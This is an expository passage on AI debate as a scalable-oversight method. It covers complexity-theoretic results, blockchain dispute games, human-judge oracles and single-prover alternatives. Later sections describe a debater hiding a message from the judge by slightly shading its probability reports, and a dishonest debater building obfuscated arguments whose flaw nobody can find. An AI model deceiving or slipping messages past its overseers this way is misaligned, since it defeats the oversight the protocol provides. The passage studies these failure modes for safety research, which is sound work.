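An older result seems to beat the $\log_2 n$ limit. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a voter who has time for only a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates, and show that if the candidates use the right format, a few randomly chosen bits are enough to tell who won. A problem is in PSPACE if and only if it has a debate in which a polynomial-time judge tosses $O(\log n)$ coins and reads a constant number of bits of the transcript, however long the question is. The judge is always right when the answer is yes and the debater defending it plays well. When the answer is no and the opponent plays well, the judge errs with probability at most one half, which drops below one in a thousand after ten independent checks.

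The two results are compatible because Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the transcript. Their judge can also read the whole question, and those reads don't count. To decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, this judge could count them and ignore the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count that as a million reads.

Tossing coins also lets the judge read less. In the single-step challenge, Bob tells the judge where to look, and most of what the judge reads is his directions. With $O(\log n)$ coin tosses, the judge can choose among polynomially many places without reading any directions. Condon and colleagues point out that without coins, a judge who reads a constant number of transcript bits can decide only problems in P, which the judge could decide without a debate.

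But a random check works only if lies leave traces all over the transcript. In an ordinary debate, a single false statement could decide everything, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. Condon and colleagues therefore have each debater restate, in every round, all the lines of play the opponent has raised so far and a reply to each. The judge reads the last two rounds. If they agree on one complete line of play, the judge checks who won it. If they don't, somebody has stalled or changed their story, and the judge compares a randomly chosen earlier pair of rounds with the final ones to find out who. For a formula with $n$ variables and a debate of $g$ rounds, a debater defending a false "yes" escapes with probability at most

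$$\frac{2(n-1)}{g-3}.$$

With 100 variables and 1,003 rounds, that is just under 20 percent.

The judge in this version still reads whole rounds. To let the judge read only a few bits, the debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads any change over many bits, and one of them adds a long proof that the judge can spot-check. The encoding and the proof make the transcript much longer. Drucker estimates that the 1995 approach increases its size at least cubically, and gives a construction whose transcript length is nearly proportional to the size of the original judge's circuit.

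### Questioning the debaters separately

Another way to shorten a debate is to stop the debaters from hearing each other. The judge sends each debater a private question and gets a private answer. Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) reports that Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved, in *Making Games Short* (1997), that one round of this can settle every problem in PSPACE and no others. With polynomially many rounds, the class becomes EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. The judge in these games tosses coins and may err with a small probability.

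If the questions and answers were public, a one-round debate would be near the bottom of the polynomial hierarchy. Keeping them private helps because neither debater can adapt an answer to what the other was asked, and the judge can choose questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. But this is hardly a debate in the everyday sense, because neither debater replies to the other, so there is no line of argument for a person to follow.

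With many rounds of private questioning, debaters provably let a polynomial-time judge decide more than it could alone, because EXP is known to be larger than P. There is no such proof for ordinary debate, since nobody has shown that PSPACE is larger than P. EXP is also the limit of private questioning, as *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) explains, because fast algorithms exist for working out who wins games with hidden information.

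In *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, Kol and Raz (2014) applied the idea to ordinary computations. A customer hires two cloud computing companies, knowing that at least one is honest but not which. If the computation is a circuit with $s$ gates and depth $d$, then $r$ rounds of private questions require about $d^{1/r}$ bits of communication, multiplied by a power of $\log s$. For a depth of a million, $d^{1/r}$ is a million with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three. The honest company's work is polynomial in $s$.

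### Who does the work?

The PSPACE results all limit the judge's work by allowing the debaters unlimited computing power. The single-step challenge doesn't always need this. If the circuit is small enough to run, Bob can run it himself and compare his values with Alice's, starting from the inputs. He points to the first gate where their values differ, where Alice has the right inputs but the wrong output. For harder PSPACE problems, though, the debaters must first play the underlying debate perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether a judge could still read so little when the debaters have limited computing power.

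*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines an earlier protocol that limits how much computation the honest debater needs. The paper gives the example of an AI system that drafts a contract, where one misplaced comma could cost millions but no expert has time to check every sentence of every draft. If checking the answer takes $T$ steps and $S$ bits of memory, the honest debater needs about $T\log T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge needs about $S\log T$ steps and consults a person a constant number of times.

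*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to write out the full argument in a form people could check. For a piece of software, that means documenting how and why every part works. A debate that focuses on one disputed point avoids this, but then Bob has to know where the error is.

In the protocol Li and colleagues published in 2026, Bob chooses at random instead. In their example, Alice defends a claim by saying that two-thirds of the papers in a field support it. If most of the papers don't, Bob has a one in four chance of hitting a false statement when he picks at random from the papers she says support it. The debate then moves to that paper, and after a fixed number of levels it ends with a single human judgement. Each debate is short, but if Bob's chance is one in four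 at each of five levels, he catches a false claim only once in 1,024 debates. The judge would need to decide about 3,000 debates to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion statements at the bottom of a tree with 99 papers or subclaims at each branch, but still a lot of human judgement for one question. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better unless more is known about how the human judge decides.

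The table below compares the main protocols. $n$ is the length of the question, $s$ and $d$ are the size and depth of a circuit that answers it, and $T$ and $S$ are the time and memory a computation needs.

| Protocol | Turns | Transcript | Judge reads | Honest debater's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving a computation | about $2S$ | about $S^2$ bits | a polynomial amount | up to $2^S$ steps |
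| Single-step challenge to a circuit | 2 | about $s$ bits | $\log_2 s+3$ bits | about $s$ steps |
| Tracing one path through a circuit | $d$ | $d$ bits | $d+1$ bits | about $s$ steps |
| Halving, then a single-step challenge to the judge's reasoning | polynomial | polynomial | $O(\log n)$ bits | up to $2^S$ steps |
| Random checks (Condon and colleagues) | polynomial | polynomial | a constant number of bits, plus the question | unlimited |
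| Private questions (Feige and Kilian) | 1 private round | polynomial | everything | unlimited |
| Doubly-efficient debate | no separate limit | at most about $T\log T$ bits | about $S\log T$ steps, with a constant number of human judgements | about $T\log T$ steps |

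## Which precisely stated questions have short debates?

If every possible yes-or-no function counts equally, almost none have short debates. A function here is a complete table of answers, with one entry for each question of $n$ bits. There are $2^n$ such questions and each entry can be 0 or 1, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions. That makes 256 functions for three-bit questions and about $10^{308}$ for ten-bit questions.

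There are far fewer judges. Debate query complexity (DQC) measures how many bits of the question and transcript a judge reads. Suppose a judge reads at most $\ell$. A flowchart can describe this judge, who reads a certain bit, goes left on 0 and right on 1, and repeats this until naming a winner after at most $\ell$ bits. The flowchart has fewer than $2^\ell$ reading instructions and at most $2^\ell$ verdicts.

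Two facts from Brown-Cohen and colleagues let us count the flowcharts. First, the flowchart fixes the function, because it determines who wins under optimal play. Second, the debaters never need more than $2^\ell$ rounds, so if $2^\ell$ is larger than $n$, it takes at most $\ell+2$ bits to write down which bit to read next. Each verdict takes one more bit. The number of functions that such judges can decide is therefore at most

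$$2^{(\ell+3)\,2^\ell}.$$

To cover most functions, $(\ell+3)\,2^\ell$ has to be about as large as $2^n$, which means that $\ell$ has to be about $n-\log_2 n$.

For questions of 1,000 bits, judges who read $\ell=990$ bits can decide at most $2^{993\times 2^{990}}$ of the $2^{2^{1000}}$ possible functions. The first exponent is about 97 percent of the second, so these judges cover at most one function in $2^{0.03\times 2^{1000}}$. A typical function therefore needs a judge who reads at least 991 bits. Without a debate, a judge who knew the function's table could read all 1,000 bits of the question and look up the answer, so for a typical function, the debate saves at most nine bits of reading.

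For the functions of $n$ bits that debate decides efficiently, the judge reads a number of bits proportional to $\log_2 n$, which is about 10 when $n$ is 1,000. To decide whether a 1,000-bit string has an odd number of 1s, the judge needs to read between 10 and 13 bits, and for any function with a circuit of a million gates, at most 23. The flowchart for a judge who reads 23 bits would fit in 27 megabytes, while the table for a typical function of 1,000 bits has about $10^{301}$ entries.

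### Are the questions people ask unusual?

The claim that most questions worth resolving have short debates therefore depends on those questions being very unusual. This weakens the claim less than it might seem to, because computers are useful even though Claude Shannon used a similar counting argument in 1949 to show that nearly every function needs an enormous circuit.

One reason for optimism is that a typical function has no description much shorter than its table of values, so nobody could ask about it. Any question that someone can state in a few pages is about one of the tiny minority of functions with short descriptions.

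But a short description doesn't guarantee a short debate. Suppose we list all the functions of 1,000 bits in the alphabetical order of their tables and take the first one that no judge can decide by reading 900 bits. That sentence defines the function, and the count guarantees that it exists. A less contrived example is deciding which statements about the addition of whole numbers are true. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any method for doing this must sometimes take more than exponential time. Every problem in PSPACE can be solved in at most exponential time, so this one is outside PSPACE.

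A better reason for optimism is that people often want to know how some process turns out, such as what a program computed or whether a bridge will hold. The halving debate applies if the process runs in small steps and its state fits in a reasonable amount of memory. People also tend to think a question is worth resolving only if somebody can imagine a way to resolve it, which suggests there is a method shorter than consulting a table.

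This reasoning draws on questions people have already settled, which are the ones whose structure they could find. But supervisors would want AI debaters mainly for unsettled questions, and success with the settled ones is weak evidence about those.

The count also covers all $2^{1000}$ questions, far more than people will ever ask. If they ask only a billion of them, a circuit with about a trillion gates can store the answers, however irregular they are, and the judge can settle a single-step challenge to that circuit by reading only 43 bits. But the judge has to know the circuit, which contains the answers. Low DQC is useful only if the judge can work from a much simpler set of rules.

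### Running the same program twice

Programs give the clearest examples of such rules. Working out what a program outputs on a given input may take a trillion steps, but each step follows from a short instruction manual.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, studied the same situation as Kol and Raz: a client hires several servers to run a program, and only one of them has to be honest. With two servers, their method works roughly like this:

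1. If both servers report the same output, the client accepts it.
2. If they disagree, the client asks each for a fingerprint of the computer's memory halfway through the run.
3. If the fingerprints match, the servers first diverged in the second half. If not, they diverged in the first half. The client halves that part again, and continues until one step is left.
4. The servers now agree on the memory before the step but not after it. The client gets the few pieces of memory that the step uses, checks them against the agreed fingerprint, and carries out the step.

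Narrowing a trillion steps down to one takes 40 halvings. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from the entire memory, so the servers don't have to send gigabytes in every round. The protocol is safe only if nobody can find two different memories with the same fingerprint. A server with unlimited computing power, which the PSPACE theorem gives the debaters, could find such a pair and cheat.

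The honest server only has to run the program, keep enough records to reproduce any intermediate state, and answer truthfully, so it doesn't need superhuman foresight. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) reports that it was efficient enough for both client and servers. Canetti and colleagues also give a single-round protocol for shallow circuits, which extends the private-questioning method of Feige and Kilian. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes protocols with competing servers as simpler and significantly more efficient than those designed for a single untrusted server.

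### Disputes with money at stake

Blockchains use the same idea. Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement by repeating each other's work, so computing on it is expensive. Arbitrum is an "optimistic rollup", a system that processes transactions elsewhere and posts only the claimed results on Ethereum. The judge is a contract, a program that runs on Ethereum.

Somebody posts a claim about Arbitrum's latest state, along with a deposit. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, which describes its current dispute protocol, anyone who knows the correct state can challenge a false claim within 6.4 days. If nobody does, Ethereum can confirm the claim. In a dispute, the two sides keep halving their disagreement, first over blocks of transactions, then over large steps within a block, and finally over small steps, according to Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works*. The contract then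 checks the last step.

Other optimistic rollups work in much the same way. *Specular* (2022) compares several dispute protocols and finds that they handle many parties differently, but all halve the record of the computation until one step is left, then check that step. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) describes a design for the Optimism rollup in which the program that executes the disputed instruction is 400 lines long. This program acts as the judge and could settle a dispute about an entire block of transactions.

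These games come close to meeting the assumptions of the PSPACE theorem. Arbitrum's software is deterministic, so only one history is correct, and an honest party can find the right move by running the standard program. Apart from bugs, the judge doesn't make mistakes. An AI system arguing about a vacation has no standard program that finds the right move, and its judge can make mistakes.

In practice, most claims are settled without anyone playing the games. An optimistic rollup treats a claim as valid unless somebody objects, and a party that knows it will lose its deposit for a false claim has a strong reason not to post one. Arbitrum's public walkthrough of a dispute replays events from Sepolia, a test network. The games are therefore mainly evidence that a credible threat of debate can support a working system, which is weaker evidence than a long record of contested cases.

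Maintaining the threat of a challenge is expensive. In a funding request on Tally, a site for votes on Arbitrum's governance, the Arbitrum Foundation asked for 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for the deposit behind its claims, plus 634 ETH to cover one challenge. Winners get their deposits back and losers forfeit theirs, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). The delays are also much longer than the computation requires. Resolving a dispute can take up to about 12 days, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation*. Tally's *Activate Arbitrum BoLD + Infura Nova Validator Whitelist* describes a two-day grace period after a dispute, during which Arbitrum's Security Council can intervene to overrule the judge.

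*Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the scheme also depends on at least one honest validator who checks the claims and is ready to start a dispute. If cheating is rare, checking seldom pays, so the paper proposes random tests of whether validators are paying attention. An attacker can also start more disputes than one honest party can afford to fight. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) deals with this by opening a few disputes at first and using the winnings to pay for roughly twice as many in the next round. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of opponents, so a thousand opponents would take about ten rounds.

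Instead of relying on debate and waiting for objections, a rollup can post a cryptographic proof that it did the computation correctly. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) notes that the result is then final as soon as the contract has verified the proof. However, *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) put the computation needed to produce the proof at several orders of magnitude more than the original task requires. Debate is attractive when that is too much, since the parties do little extra work unless somebody objects. If producing proofs comes to require little enough computation, the second debater will no longer be needed.

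### Seventeen million lines of proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that it would be far too long for any human to check on paper.

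This looks like an ideal subject for a short debate. Twenty-five halvings would narrow a dispute about 17 million lines to a single line. Bob wouldn't even need the halvings, because the whole proof is already written out. He could name the bad line in 25 bits, as in the single-step challenge. (A single line can still set off a long calculation, so the judge might have to break it down further.)

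But nobody needs Bob, because a computer can check the whole proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (the definitions and theorems that make up the exported proof) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A second checker, written independently in another programming language, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. A debate about a bad line would help only a judge without access to a large computer, such as a contract on Ethereum.

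A formal proof corresponds to NP, since it is a single, very long statement that the judge can verify. Some PSPACE problems, like who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves, seem to have no such proofs, but no real debater can play perfectly on a large board. Among precisely stated questions, debate is most useful for computations that the debaters can run but the judge can't, and for which a proof would be unavailable or take too much work.

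One obstacle to putting questions in a form that a machine can check is the length of formal proofs. Mathematicians measure this with the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog in September 2026 that he suspected this factor was very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why people had formalized so few of its theorems. The extra length matters less when an AI system writes the proof. As formalizing takes less effort, machines can check the answers to more questions, and fewer questions need a debate.

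One part of checking the Riemann proof did need human judgement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after checking that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that the proof is valid. Software could do nearly all the work on the last three checks. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had examined the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

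The statement is short. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor $-2(n+1)$ for any natural number $n$, then the real part of $s$ is $1/2$. Bob might object that this excludes the known zeros at $-4$ and $-6$ but not the one at $-2$, which would make the statement false. Alice would reply that natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so $n=0$ gives $-2$. The judge can look this up, and the objection fails after one exchange.

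A dispute about whether Mathlib's zeta function is the one mathematicians mean would take longer. Sutherland's export of the statement, together with four related ones and the material they depend on, contains 51,692 declarations, which is a small fraction of the proof but still a lot to read. Good indirect evidence suggests that the definitions are right. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work. They also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which concerns primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and a serious mistake in the definitions might well have made that impossible. A proof checker can confirm these theorems, but a mathematician still has to decide whether they are enough to show that the formal function is the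 intended one.

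## Does the result hold when the judge is a person?

In the PSPACE theorem, the judge $H$ is an algorithm, so anyone can write down exactly how it decides. The single-step challenge to the judge's reasoning depends on this, because Alice has to write out that reasoning gate by gate. She can ask a person whether a study has a clear flaw, and she may be able to predict the answer, but she can't write out the reasoning behind it because nobody has a formula for how a person decides.

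In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore represent human judgement as an oracle, computer scientists' term for a box that anyone can ask questions but nobody can look inside. Formally, it is a function

$$\mathcal{O}:\{0,1\}^l\to\{0,1\}$$

that takes a question of $l$ bits and gives a yes or no in one step. The same box can stand for other things that people can consult but not derive, such as search results or sensor readings.

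A task is then a program $M$ that can query the oracle as it runs. For a language model, the program can be a set of instructions in plain language. The correct answer to a question $x$ is $M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)$, the program's output when people answer all its queries. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, describes the goal as giving the AI the same incentives in training that unlimited human judgement would give it. A debate that works as intended will therefore get an answer wrong if unlimited human judgement would.

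### One verdict for a whole literature review

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives an AI system this plan:

1. Find the studies on caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Drop any study with a clear methodological flaw. Keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results using a standard statistical model.
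4. Measure what explains the differences between the studies.

Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement. If the search turns up 2,000 studies, checking the review directly could take 2,000 human verdicts. In the debate version, it takes at most one:

1. Alice writes out the whole review. Wherever the plan calls for a human verdict, she writes the verdict she predicts.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, either because Alice departed from the plan or because she mispredicted a verdict.
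3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

This is the single-step challenge, except that some of the steps are human verdicts. Alice might exclude a large trial that found no benefit, predicting that people would call it flawed. Bob challenges that prediction, a person reads the trial and finds no clear flaw, and Bob wins. As in the odd-or-even example, a wrong conclusion requires a wrong step, and Bob can find it by doing the review himself.

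As in the doubly-efficient protocol described earlier, the honest debater needs $O(T\log T)$ time for a review of $T$ steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a precise sense in which telling the truth is easier than lying. The judge now needs only $O(l\log T)$ time, because they read one step instead of whole states of the computation.

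The count of human verdicts excludes the debaters' use of the oracle. In the theory, Alice and Bob can consult it as often as they like, but in practice they predict what people would say, using what they learned in training, and only the judge's questions go to real people. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately. If Bob is wrong about what people think of a trial, he may challenge a step that they would approve, and lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether less accurate predictions would be enough.

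The researcher can also have Alice propose a plan and justify it. The first part of the program is then to check that each step of her justification is clearly correct. The guarantee still holds as long as people could have verified her whole argument given enough time.

### When people disagree

Twenty readers might not agree on whether a trial has a clear flaw. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each verdict as the answer of a person chosen at random. Alice now has to predict what share of people would say yes. For each step of the review:

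1. Alice states a probability, say 0.75 that a reader would call the trial flawed.
2. The debaters produce two random numbers between 0 and 1 by questioning copies of each other. They add the numbers and drop the whole-number part.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, Alice records the trial as flawed. Otherwise, she records it as sound.
4. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate.

If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33, which becomes 0.33, so Alice records a flaw. The result is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater can't control it. If Bob stops the debate, the judge polls people about that one trial, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 0.75. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the review's final answer.

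Small errors in many predictions could add up to a large error in the conclusion, so the theorem requires that, for some fixed $K$, changing each verdict's probability by at most $\delta$ changes the probability that the program outputs yes by less than $K\delta$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two ways of summarizing a survey. Suppose that 1,000 people have definite answers, but each answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being recorded wrongly. On average, the share of yes answers moves by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the question is whether an odd number of people said yes, the result is wrong about 43 percent of the time.

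Suppose the program outputs yes more than 2/3 of the time when the answer is yes, and less than 1/3 of the time when it is no. Then an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of debates when the answer is yes, and an honest Bob limits her to at most 2/5 when it is no. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable.

The number of human verdicts is $O(K^2)$, which doesn't depend on the length of the review. But $K$ can be roughly as large as $T$, in which case the debate requires more human verdicts than asking people everything. The method saves work only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$.

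Even then, the constant is enormous. To settle a disputed step, the judge polls

$$r=192\,d^2\ln 100,\qquad d=\lceil 150K\rceil$$

people. With $K=1$, that comes to about 20 million. A team that simply carried out the review of 2,000 studies, asking one person about each, would need 2,000 verdicts. With these numbers, debate saves human effort only on tasks that need tens of millions of verdicts.

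The proof needs so many people because the judge has to measure the share very precisely. With $K=1$, Alice loses if her prediction differs from the poll by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Polling 400 people would measure a share near 75 percent to within about four points. That might be good enough for a review in which small errors mostly cancel out, but the theorem doesn't cover such a review.

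The theorem also allows for disagreement among people but not for their errors. If three-quarters of people would call a sound trial flawed, an honest Alice has to report 0.75. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debate can still work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

### Could one debater be enough?

If the judge is an algorithm that can toss coins, Bob isn't needed to reach PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince such a judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, with a small chance of error. This result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

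The proof turns logic into algebra. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "$x$ and not $y$" becomes $x(1-y)$, which gives the right value for every combination of 0s and 1s. The expression also has a value at other numbers, such as $-12$ when $x$ is 3 and $y$ is 5. The judge questions Alice about points like this, chosen at random. To defend a false claim, she has to commit to the wrong polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. If the degree is 10 and the judge picks from a million points, her chance of getting away with it is at most 1 in 100,000.

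This doesn't work for a person, because "Does this trial have a clear flaw?" has a yes or no answer, but the version in which one bit of the question is 3 has no answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE is false in general once computations can consult an oracle. The halving debate still works, because the judge checks only one ordinary step and can put any question in that step to a person.

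Without Bob, the judge doesn't know which verdict to check. If Alice has misreported one verdict out of 2,000, checking 20 at random will miss it 99 percent of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer and the answers are unrelated, the judge has to check them all.

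Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. The first is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. Alice commits to her full list of questions and answers by sending a fingerprint of it, then gives a cryptographic proof that her conclusion follows from the list. The judge picks random entries for Alice to reveal, and people check them. If the computation can tolerate 1 percent of wrong answers, about 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching a list with more errors than that. In general, the judge needs $O(1/\varepsilon)$ human checks. This version is secure only if Alice has limited computing power. The paper also gives versions that are secure without that limit, but they require more work from the judge.

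Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes anyway. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That would help with random mistakes, but it does little against a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose the caffeine review depends on one large trial. With one verdict per study, Alice has to falsify 1 of 2,000 answers, or 0.05 percent. With five verdicts per study, she has to falsify 3 of 10,000, or 0.03 percent, so random checks would be even less likely to catch her.

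The second exception is an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial. A single query is then enough, even if the computation isn't robust. People can convert a database into this form, but nobody knows how to convert human judgement.

Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities, one of them truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't require equal abilities, since the honest side can win against a much more powerful opponent. But when Alice lies, Bob has to be able to redo her work, and he has to try to expose her.

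### What Bob is for

A result from October 2026 seems to suggest that Bob is unnecessary. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether an AI system could prove, for instance, that an employee is fit to work at heights without revealing the employee's medical records. They show that this is impossible in general. To extend this impossibility result to debate, they prove that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a protocol with one prover and the same guarantees, in which the judge also plays Bob's part.

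This doesn't contradict the impossibility result that Chen and colleagues cite, because the new judge asks more questions. If the original judge asks $q_J$ questions and the honest Bob asks $q_B$, the new judge asks $q_J+q_B$. In the caffeine review, that could mean 2,001 human verdicts instead of one. A judge that patient could have carried out the plan without Alice. So when the honest debaters are efficient, Bob saves a patient judge work but doesn't let the judge solve any new problems.

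The judge could try to avoid the extra work by running Bob on a computer and relying on his predictions of what people would say, but this is still debate and works only if Bob is trying to win. A person can catch Bob when he challenges a sound step, but nobody will notice if he lets a false one pass.

Chiesa and colleagues offer another way to use only one prover: the oracle digitally signs each answer. Alice proves that she holds signed answers leading to her conclusion, and the judge doesn't need to ask for any verdicts. This works well if the oracle is a database, but a person would have to give and sign all 2,000 verdicts, because Alice can't forge signatures for the ones she predicts.

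| Method | What it relies on | Verdicts from real people |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the program | enough human time | up to $T$ |
| Debate with fixed verdicts | an honest debater who can do the whole task | at most 1 |
| Debate with varying verdicts | the same, and a small $K$ | about $K^2$ times a very large constant |
| One prover, robust task | a result that survives a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers | about $1/\varepsilon$, times a constant |
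| One prover, signed answers | a trusted signer | up to $T$ |

### Winning with a hidden message

When people's verdicts vary, even an honest Alice can only estimate probabilities, so the judge has to tolerate small errors in hers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how else she could use that tolerance.

In an example from Holland and colleagues, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but Alice also wants to hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Let $Q$ be $+1$ if neglect was the cause and $-1$ if it wasn't. At each step, Alice estimates the probability honestly, then adds $\Delta Q$ before reporting it. Holland and colleagues proved that if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, she still wins about as often as the program outputs yes, as she would with honest reports. But each altered report slightly changes the odds of what goes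 into the transcript. Over $T$ rounds, the information the transcript reveals about $Q$ grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, until there is little left to reveal.

With $K=1$, the largest shading this result allows is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, so a debate of a few hundred rounds would reveal very little this way. The paper measures only how much information the transcript contains, and a judge who doesn't know what to look for may never notice that information.

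The verdict about the bridge is as reliable as before, but the result undermines the idea that rewarding correct verdicts fully determines how a debater behaves. When the judge is noisy, a range of slightly different reports win equally often, so a reward for winning gives Alice no reason to choose the most accurate one.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a pattern of errors as well as a single one. The judge averages Alice's errors over the last $W$ rounds, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. With $W=256$, this reduces Alice's chance of winning with a constant shading of 1/2,400 to at most 1/150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time. But the judge has to audit 256 steps instead of one. Alice could also shade up in odd rounds and down in even rounds when $Q$ is $+1$, and do the reverse when it is $-1$.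 Her errors would then average about zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the constant shading they studied.

### How good does the judge have to be?

Doubly-efficient debate needs a task that breaks down into steps people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that such a breakdown should exist even for AI work that seems not to have one, if that work and human judgement are both computations. The argument relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown.

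But a version of the argument that a person can check may be far too long to write out. If the AI system needs 1,000 steps and the human version needs the cube of that, a person would have a billion steps to check. The post gives the example of a model that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. Explaining that shortcut in steps a person could check might take as many steps as there are data points. The debaters could try to expand only the steps they disagree about, but this runs into the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw.

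People also have to judge the steps correctly. Suppose they are wrong about 1 percent of questions of the relevant kind. If the researcher wrote the plan for the caffeine review, we might expect about 20 wrong verdicts out of 2,000, and a robust review could still reach the right conclusion. If Alice wrote it, she could look for a plan whose decisive steps all fall within that 1 percent, just as she could exploit the judge who thought 15 was prime. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how they will do against a debater who can choose the questions.

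Irving and Askell raised a similar worry in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where they describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could end up making unbiased decisions. A judge who accepts anything that confirms their bias could become more biased, since the best way to win would be to appeal to that bias. This suggests that debate makes judges better only if they start above some threshold of ability, and makes them worse if they start below it.

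Condorcet's jury theorem shows that majority voting has a threshold like this. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right 40 percent of the time, that falls to about 2 percent. Debate has no such formula, and Irving and Askell call their threshold "only intuition". They say the region between helping and harming could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

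One hope is that researchers could find or train "superjudges", much as Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. But to tell whether someone judges debates well, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, and debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer another way. The superjudges' skill would have to carry over from the first kind of question to the second.

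## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

In the prime-counting debate, Bob knows the true counts, so he can always see which half Alice got wrong. The PSPACE theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, which lets him do this in every debate. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

Beth Barnes, who studied debate with Christiano at OpenAI, described the original hope on Daniel Filan's AI alignment podcast, AXRP. One debater has a whole tree of arguments in mind, and the other follows one branch down, looking for a flaw. If that branch ends at a sound statement, the judge can trust the entire tree, because an opponent who knew of a flaw would have gone there instead. But in trials with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater can often make an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false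 conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate. They changed the rules to fix several other problems but had no fix for this one.

### How to hide a false step

Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim $F$, that there are seven primes up to 16. She picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can check and that has about an even chance of being true, such as "The $10^{100}$th digit of pi is even." She then claims that $A$ is true, and that if $A$ is true, so is $F$.

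Together these claims imply $F$, so at least one of them must be false. If the digit is odd, $A$ is false, and if it is even, the "if" claim is false. Bob knows this, but he can't tell which claim to attack without knowing the digit.

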